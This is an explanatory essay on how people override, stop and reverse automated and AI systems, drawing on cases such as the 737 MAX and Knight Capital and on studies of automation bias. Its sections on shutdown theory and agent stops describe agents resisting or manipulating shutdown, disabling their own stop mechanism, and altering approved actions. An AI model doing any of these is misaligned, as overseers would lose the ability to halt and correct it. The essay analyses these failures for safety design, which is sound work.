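| Faulty trading system | 5 s | 30 s | 10 s | 5 s | 50 s | 20 s |

The loan applicant wants to buy a house, and the seller will wait 14 days. She complains on the fifth day and the bank approves her loan on the ninth, so the override succeeds. If the bank relied instead on a monthly check of refusals to find mistakes, it could take 30 days to detect this one and 34 to correct it. The bank could still approve the loan then, but the seller would already have sold the house to someone else.

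The car is travelling at 30 metres per second and hands back control 300 metres before a closed lane, so the driver has 10 seconds to respond and needs eight. If she were reading and took seven seconds instead of four to understand the situation, she would need 11 seconds and would hit the barrier. Better training or a clearer warning might shorten her response. The manufacturer could also give her more time by making the car slow down before it hands back control, since at half the speed it would take 20 seconds to cover the same distance.

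The trading system loses $5,000 a second, and the firm can't absorb more than $100,000, so it has 20 seconds to stop the system. By the time a trader disconnects it, the loss is $250,000. Disconnecting it prevents further losses, but too late to stay within the firm's limit. Where harm builds up gradually, whether a system counts as overridable depends on how much harm somebody has decided to tolerate. An automatic cut-off at $50,000 would act after 10 seconds, and people would exercise their judgement beforehand, when setting that limit. Reversal would help little because, as Perez notes of a similar case, unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

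People's response times also vary. A driver who usually needs eight seconds will sometimes need twelve, so a designer who plans for the typical response will leave some drivers without enough time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and Boeing planned for pilots to respond to it quickly. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force two aircraft into repeated dives that the pilots eventually could not pull out of. Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST,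 *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

Boeing put an MCAS failure in the less severe "major" category partly because it had concluded that pilots would respond within four seconds, as Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains. Yet one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) describes a November 2012 email in which a Boeing employee noted the long reaction time and asked whether the system's risk rating should be raised. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It had no legal duty to do so, and Business Jet Traveler notes that federal guidelines used the same four-second assumption. Boeing later let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser further, and in more flight conditions,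 without repeating the safety assessments. This probably also gave pilots less time to respond.

The pilots also lacked information. AirInsight quotes the House committee's finding that, hours after the FAA approved the redesign, Boeing sought and received permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. An alert that should have told crews when their sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* adds that Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training.

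The aircraft had a means of overriding MCAS, but the Lion Air crew had no real power to use it, even though they had authority, general flying skill and every reason to act. They could override a single dive by pulling the nose up, but MCAS could then begin another. To stop it for good, they had to recognise what kind of fault they had and use the switches that cut power to the motor moving the stabiliser. The simulator result counts against the argument Boeing could make, that pilots already trained for a runaway stabiliser and didn't need to know its cause. The result came from only one pilot, but he was a professional tester and still took more than twice as long as Boeing assumed.

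Boeing and the FAA sent warnings to pilots before the second crash, but the House committee judged them inadequate to prevent it. A written warning can supply missing knowledge, but it doesn't give a crew more time to react. The stop that finally worked was grounding the whole fleet. Perez recounts that China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the FAA followed two days later, the last of the main aviation regulators to do so. Unlike either crew, regulators had days to decide and could compare two crashes.

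### The Davis station escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened round his throat. Riders had plenty of time to stop the escalator and a simple control for doing so, but Perez reports that people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* puts the number who walked past at about twelve and the first emergency call at roughly 18 minutes.

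The escalator's stop button needed no special skill to use, and the transit authority's statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident* confirms that anyone may press it in an emergency. A rider who saw McCluskey in the first minute could have stopped the escalator within seconds. The escalator was therefore overridable, whether or not anyone used the button.

A dozen people in a row failed to use the escalator's stop button, so one might object that it wasn't a real control. Two of the riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so at least some were willing to help but either did not notice the button or did not think of it. Sterz and colleagues assume that an overseer knows what a stop button is, but someone who knows this may still not remember it in an emergency. This is a good reason to test controls on the people who will have to use them. The escalator case still differs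 from the 737 MAX, because the transit authority had marked the button, while Boeing had removed the information pilots needed.

After the death, the authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator trapped a woman by her clothing. Axios (2026) reports that a bystander pressed the button to help free her, though she still went to hospital. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The campaign may explain the different outcome, but two incidents with different bystanders aren't enough to establish that.

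Nobody in February, including the riders, had been assigned to watch the escalator closely enough to intervene. Oversight, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, requires an organisation to assign people to the role and train them for it. Letting anyone stop the escalator can also weaken accountability, because it may be impossible to find out afterwards who pressed the button. This matters because an emergency stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator was strangled.

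## How overrides, stops and reversals are built

An escalator's emergency stop can throw riders because it takes effect at once. Washington's escalators also had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps gently to rest within 60 inches, according to a 1989 newspaper report that Perez cites. Whoever builds a stop has to decide who can trigger it, how the machine comes to rest and what condition the machine ends up in. With an AI agent, the builder also has to deal with work the agent has already passed to other computers.

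### Stop categories and safe states

IEC 60204-1 (EN 60204-1 in Europe), an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled | Cut immediately |
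| 1 | Controlled | Cut once the machine has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled | Stays on |

Some machines use all three stop categories, including the robot arms in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. If an arm is swinging a heavy part, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, and momentum and the brakes determine where the part ends up. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before losing power. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay on after the arm has stopped, so it can resume quickly.

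Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies, as wenglor's *Stop Category* notes, presumably because the machine could move again while its motors still have power. The emergency-stop standard outlined in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a 2006 edition since replaced, allows only categories 0 and 1. It requires the stop command to stay in force until someone resets it where it was triggered. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. Without these rules, someone could reset the machine from another room and start it while a colleague's sleeve was still caught.

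Each of these stops should leave the machine in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. A saw is in a safe state when it is motionless with the power off. In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. If they do not respond to an alarm, sensors and valves can start the shutdown automatically, with relief valves and physical containment as further protection. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that losing power or signal, for example when a cable is cut, also moves the plant towards its safe state.

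Railways used the same principle long before computers. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over a warning detonator on the track had to stop and, if no other signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal.

Cutting power can also disable whatever holds a hazard in place. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the air then leaked away until the train began to roll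 just before 1 a.m. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The shutdown was one of many causes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including the decision to rely on a locomotive that was not in proper working order. The firefighters shut down the burning engine, as most people would, but nobody present realised that it was also holding the train in place.

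A bank's agent can be in a similar position when it moves money between accounts. If someone cuts its power after it has taken $500 from one account but before adding it to the other, the money is missing from both. A safe state for this agent would have an intact log, no half-finished changes and no instructions waiting to run.

### Where an AI agent can be halted

An agent's model and the conventional program that carries out its requests often run on different companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt such a system, but a halt at any one of them does not stop everything.

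| Place | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Tools and credentials | Blocks access to a service, such as email | A program that may retry or use another tool | Deployer |
| The program's server | Shuts the program down | Requests already sent, and the possibility of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
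| The model's servers | Stop answering requests | The program, with its tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Effects on other systems | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Turns the equipment off | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

The first four matter most to a bank, because hardly any deployer controls the last two. Suppose the bank's agent has placed 40 emails in the mail server's queue and scheduled 60 reminders for the next day with a calendar service. A manager notices that the emails contain the wrong customers' details and cuts off the model. The agent writes nothing new, but the mail server still sends the emails and the calendar service still sends the reminders. Revoking the agent's email password stops it from adding to the queue, but someone still has to empty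 the queue. A shutdown of the program's server may last only a minute, because hosting software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly.

The order of these steps also matters. The bank could first revoke the agent's credentials, then clear the queue and the scheduled reminders, copy the logs, and finally shut the program down. If it shut the program down first, the queued emails would still go out, and the records needed to trace who received them might be destroyed.

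The bank might not be able to carry out the whole sequence alone, since other companies may run the model, the mail server and the calendar. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and conclude that no single organisation can make agents reliable and secure. The bank therefore needs to know before an incident whom to call at each company and what that company can halt. Where several agents work together, the channel they use to communicate is another place to intervene.

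### Keeping the stop outside the agent

Perez objects to the simplest way of building a stop, which is to write "stop when a manager tells you to" in the agent's instructions, because even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. Capable agents have sometimes resisted being stopped. An agent could also fail to stop because it misunderstood the message or was stuck in a long task that never checks for one. A mail server that rejects the agent's password works in all of these cases.

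Perez therefore argues that the agent should play no part in deciding whether a stop command is valid and should be unable to disable the mechanism that enforces it. A separate system should check who sent the command and whether that person has the authority. Without this check, a stranger could halt the bank's agent. The check takes time, though, which is why an escalator's stop button doesn't require a password. If a system can do serious harm within seconds, a bank might let any employee pause it but allow only a few to restart it.

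A separate safety system also needs its own protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers, which were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent's stop mechanism would be similarly exposed if it ran on a separate computer but the agent had an administrator password for that computer.

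One proposal is to build the stop into the processors that run large models, so that they work only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation. The system would then halt unless a person acted, which reverses the usual default. A dead man's pedal in a train works similarly, applying the brakes if the driver releases it. But when a driver near Sydney had a fatal heart attack in 2003, the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Renewals could likewise continue without oversight if whoever made them stopped looking at the evidence. A missed renewal could also halt a system that a hospital needed, so the processors would need a safe state to fall back on.

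### Interventions short of a stop

The best response to a fault is often less drastic than stopping the system. Herrmann describes a car that is parking itself when its owner sees small children approaching. She can pause the car until they have passed. If it is about to roll over tree roots, she can take the wheel or tell the car to turn back sooner this time. Herrmann argues that to make such choices practical, a control should show people the relevant part of the process, suggest what they can do, and make an intervention easy to start, end and revise.

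Operators can also use the mildest interventions to test whether the system is right. In another of Herrmann's examples, an AI system warns that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator gets a spare pump ready but keeps the old one running to see whether the warning was correct. She could also raise the level of pressure variation that triggers a warning, after checking whether the new level would still have caught past failures.

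The equivalent for agents is to reduce permissions in steps. Perez calls this a soft stop, while a hard stop revokes the agent's identity altogether. If the bank's agent started addressing emails oddly, the bank could first let it draft emails but not send them, then limit it to reading files, and only then remove its access. This approach works best with some warning. In one study cited by Perez, a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent took a step every second, a person would have less than four seconds on average to respond, so software would have to make the first reduction.

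An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts it. OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks, recommends requiring approval before consequential actions and granting only the permissions a task needs. The gate is effective only if it is in the program that carries out the action and each approval applies to one exact version of that action. Otherwise, an agent could change an email's recipient after a manager had approved it. The gate should also refuse an action if nobody responds.

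Reviewers' time quickly limits how many actions a bank can gate. If an agent proposes 300 actions an hour and a careful review takes 30 seconds, the bank needs two and a half hours of reviewing for each hour the agent works. A single reviewer would have to decide on each action in 12 seconds to keep up. The bank would do better to reserve its gates for actions that are hard to undo.

Staged commits reduce the number of actions that are hard to undo. In a database, a group of changes can remain provisional until the program commits them, and if anything goes wrong before then, the database discards them all. This would prevent the missing $500, because either both accounts would change or neither would. An agent can similarly work on a copy of the bank's files. A person or an automatic test then compares the copy with the original, and the bank applies the changes only if the comparison looks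 right. For emails, the nearest equivalent is an outbox that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it.

### Rollback, compensation and what neither can repair

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, which requires a record of that state. If the bank's agent overwrote a customer's salary and the system didn't save the old figure, the bank cannot restore it. Restoring the whole database from the previous night's copy would correct the salary but also erase every legitimate payment made since. Overridability here depends on traceability, because to reverse only the agent's changes, the bank needs a log that distinguishes them from everyone else's and records the value before each change.

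A rollback also takes time to reach every copy of a system. In its internal standard for responsible AI, published in 2022, Microsoft asks developers to describe their plan for rolling a system back or turning features off, and to say how long each takes to reach all endpoints. Many deployed agents have no such safeguards, according to a survey of agent security that Perez cites.

When a program can't restore the earlier state, for example after the bank's agent has given a loan to the wrong customer, it may be able to take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If one step fails, the software carries out the compensating actions for the steps before it, in reverse order.

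| Step taken | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened a loan account | Close the account | An entry in the customer's history |
| 2. Paid out $20,000 | Ask for the money back | A debt, if the customer has spent it |
| 3. Emailed a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer's disappointment, and any plans she made |

The bank would start with the correction, then recover the money, and close the account last. Each compensation can itself fail, so it needs a log entry and somebody to check that it worked.

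The table also shows that the chance of a clean reversal depends on who controls the result. The bank can change its own records at any time, but it can recover a payment only if the customer or another bank cooperates, perhaps under a court order. Nobody can make a stranger forget a salary he has read, give back the weeks in which a wrongly refused applicant lost the house, or undo a physical injury. When designers can choose the order of an agent's steps, they should put the irreversible ones last, after every check that could prevent them.

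### Knight Capital and the trading kill switch

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that routed orders automatically. The program was not an AI system. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

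The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. Its servers still held the code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

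On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

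Knight could have detected the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high.

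Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse because the earlier version contained the defect, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. A rollback helps only if somebody knows that the old version is safe under present conditions.

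A limit that automatically blocked further orders would have worked even if no one understood the cause. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A US rule in force since 2011 required brokers to have controls that prevented orders beyond a preset financial threshold. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

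The EU later wrote a stop into its rules for algorithmic trading. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. According to the recitals, a withdrawal is effective only if the firm knows who or what is behind an order. Knight's staff, looking at an account that mixed several sources, lacked this information. Article 12 has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

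*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single kill button, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. It also recommends gradual procedures for firms that do have a single button, because withdrawing all orders at once could disrupt the market.

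Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight, because millions of its orders had already become trades with other parties and the router would have replaced any that Knight cancelled. Other parts of the regulation address these problems. Before using an algorithm, a firm must limit the value and number of its orders and the positions it can build up. Its testing must ensure that staff can switch the algorithm off if necessary in stressed market conditions. Once a year, the firm must test its systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, which might have exposed the delays in Knight's monitoring tool. The firm must record who made and who approved each material change to the software.

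The rules also provide for a stop outside the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member can't do so itself or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. Venues can also cancel completed trades when their own systems malfunction, a reversal no single trader could achieve. In 2012, Knight's trades made up over half of the trading in 37 stocks and moved their prices by more than ten per cent. Some other investors got worse prices as a result and some got better ones. Knight could not have undone those effects by selling its unwanted shares.

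### Whether a system has reason to permit an override

The controls described so far are meant to work whatever the agent's goals. In separate work, researchers study whether designers could build an agent with no reason to resist these controls.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine is considering an action that would be worth U to a person, where U may be positive or negative. The machine wants what is best for the person but does not know U. It can act at once, which is worth the average value E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to the person, who knows U, lets the action proceed if U is positive and presses the off switch if it is negative. Deferring is worth

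E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. A machine in this position therefore never does worse by letting the person control the off switch.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine defers, the person permits the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more because the person knows whether the action is good.

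People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this is 2, the same as acting. Above that error rate, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

The break-even point falls as the machine becomes more confident. If the machine assigns probability p to the action being good, where p is at least 0.5, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p. A machine that is 95 per cent sure would therefore defer only to a person who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Because p is the machine's own estimate, an overconfident machine would stop deferring too soon, when the person most needs the switch.

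The game's strongest assumption is that the machine already aims to satisfy the person's preferences and is uncertain only about what they are. Russell, who worked on the game, argues that only such a machine would reliably allow people to switch it off. Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a system trained on data. The game also assumes that waiting loses no value. If a delay reduced the payoff by 4 in the first example, the machine would gain nothing by deferring, even to a person who never makes mistakes.

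*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. A person sometimes interrupts the agent by replacing the action it chose with another. The agent may treat these interruptions as part of its environment and learn to avoid the situations where they occur. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without any interruptions.

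Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on a small detail of how it learns. Suppose one route leads to a place where continuing is worth 10 and being halted is worth 0, and a person halts the agent there half the time. A second route is worth 7, and nobody interrupts the agent on it. An agent using the Sarsa method learns from the actions that actually happen, so it values the first route at (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 and comes to prefer the second. An agent using Q-learning values a place by the best action available there, so it still values the first route at 10 and keeps choosing it despite the interruptions.

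Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a modified form of Sarsa can be. Their result assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must be infrequent enough for it to learn what would have happened without them. The result covers only what the agent learns in the long run and gives no protection before then. Agents built on large language models meet too many different situations to satisfy the assumption. An agent could also have reasons to avoid interruption that it did not learn from being interrupted.

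Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) proves three theorems about agents that pursue goals competently and have a shutdown button. Under assumptions that seem modest, such agents often try to stop someone from pressing the button, or to get someone to press it, even when they have to give something up to do so.

In a simplified case, designers want an agent that processes loan files to be indifferent to its shutdown button, so they make it value being shut down exactly as much as finishing ten files. But the agent prefers to finish more files. When it can finish eleven, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and when it can finish only nine, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The designers can make it indifferent at one level of success but not at every level.

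This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and values B the same as C, it also prefers A to C. It also assumes that they are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley has suggested giving up completeness. The agent would then have no preference between being shut down and finishing any number of files, and adding one more file would not create one. It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce such preferences in a large model.

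Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse. Imagine an agent that gains 1 unit of value for every day it runs, but values each day at only half as much as the day before. The future beyond today is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or 1 unit in total, so the agent would give up at most 1 unit to avoid a permanent shutdown tonight. If it instead values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, the future is worth 99 units. People want patient agents for long projects, but patience also increases how much an agent would give up to keep running. The theorems do not imply that every agent will interfere with its shutdown button, because an agent may lose more by interfering than it would gain.

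Conitzer proposes making shutdown an agent's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. A weak agent can't reach its own off switch, so it does the useful work. An agent strong enough to escape its containment would switch itself off. Perez points out that this protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent rank the stop command above every other goal. They acknowledge that this also requires the surrounding equipment and software to be able to reach a safe state once the agent obeys.

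## Whether people use the power to override, and who is blamed

People who review an AI system's decisions or actions can make the mistake of accepting an output they should have rejected or rejecting one they should have accepted.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a bank officer overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no warning. In a commission error, a person acts on bad advice, as when the officer refuses a sound applicant because of a faulty score. Complex tasks and time pressure make both errors more likely.

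The opposite tendency, to ignore a machine's advice even when it is good, does extra damage when people reject the advice selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) gives an example from Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient bail recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had introduced the tool to reform bail, but it increased racial disparities in release. Discretion can also do good. In Virginia, judges regularly departed from a sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

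### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose the bank's scoring software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. An officer reviews them all, catches 40 per cent of the errors, and wrongly reverses 4 per cent of the correct decisions.

| | Software alone | After her review |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors that remain | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions she reverses | 0 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 68 |

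The officer corrects 40 per cent of the software's 50 wrong decisions but also reverses 4 per cent of its 950 correct ones. She therefore fixes 20 decisions and spoils 38, which raises the total number of errors from 50 to 68. To reduce the total, she would have to reverse fewer than 20 correct decisions, or about 2.1 per cent. If the software made 200 errors, the same officer would fix 80 and spoil 32, and the total would fall to 152. Reviewers therefore have to become more selective as the software improves.

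This count treats all errors as equally bad. If each error she caught would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one she introduced, her review would still be worth having. To tell whether review helps, a bank needs to know both the catch rate and how often its reviewers overturn correct decisions.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

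A technical fault then fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent if it was not. The outcomes suggest that they were right to treat these cases differently, since social workers went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

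The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and the evidence that they caught such scores was clear only at the top of the scale. When the software wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still ordered it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all cases with that label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong, and they had done the job before the software was introduced. The software also didn't explain its scores, and an explanation might have persuaded them to stop checking. But many of the scoring errors were small, and nobody varied the working conditions to find out which conditions mattered. Workers who learn the job with the score in front of them may do less well.

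### Judges who overrode a working algorithm

Bail judges in a large city on the US east coast also overrode algorithmic recommendations, with much worse results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

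The law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended, so judges and an algorithm can be compared on those outcomes. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm could have released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores, and the better chooser is the one whose released defendants miss court or are rearrested less often. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from the behaviour of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

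On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, higher than the algorithm's would have. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

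The two studies are compatible because the tasks were different. The screeners had to notice that something had gone wrong with a score, and they had the records to check it against. The judges were trying to predict people's behaviour better than an algorithm that was working properly, which may be considerably harder. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they rarely learned much that was new.

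*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites several other studies in which judges often overrode recommendations, so following the machine too readily does not seem to be the main problem there. But Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that, in borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases somebody on the algorithm's advice has less to fear personally if the release turns out badly.

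### Recruiters, lenders and doctors

Lawmakers often hope that human reviewers will stop a biased system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant had really performed. Participants had either no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

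The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This was still enough to change who benefited. Without AI, participants had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality.

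Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but their data support a weaker claim. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with either AI or none, so the fair AI did little to change the effect of their prejudices. In interviews, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a bank may not be able to rely on its staff to object. By contrast, Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, stress the importance of human oversight for reducing bias in recruitment.

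Doctors are also vulnerable to bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. That half scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other half. All of the physicians had already taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Good advice does not guarantee better decisions either. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient.

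### Approving what an agent does

An agent that asks permission before each action gives its user a chance to override it every time, but users rarely do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless. To find out whether they were, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and at some point in each session replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, but the testers did not know that.

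Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' problems with files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's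 files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since it may only mean that they are tired.

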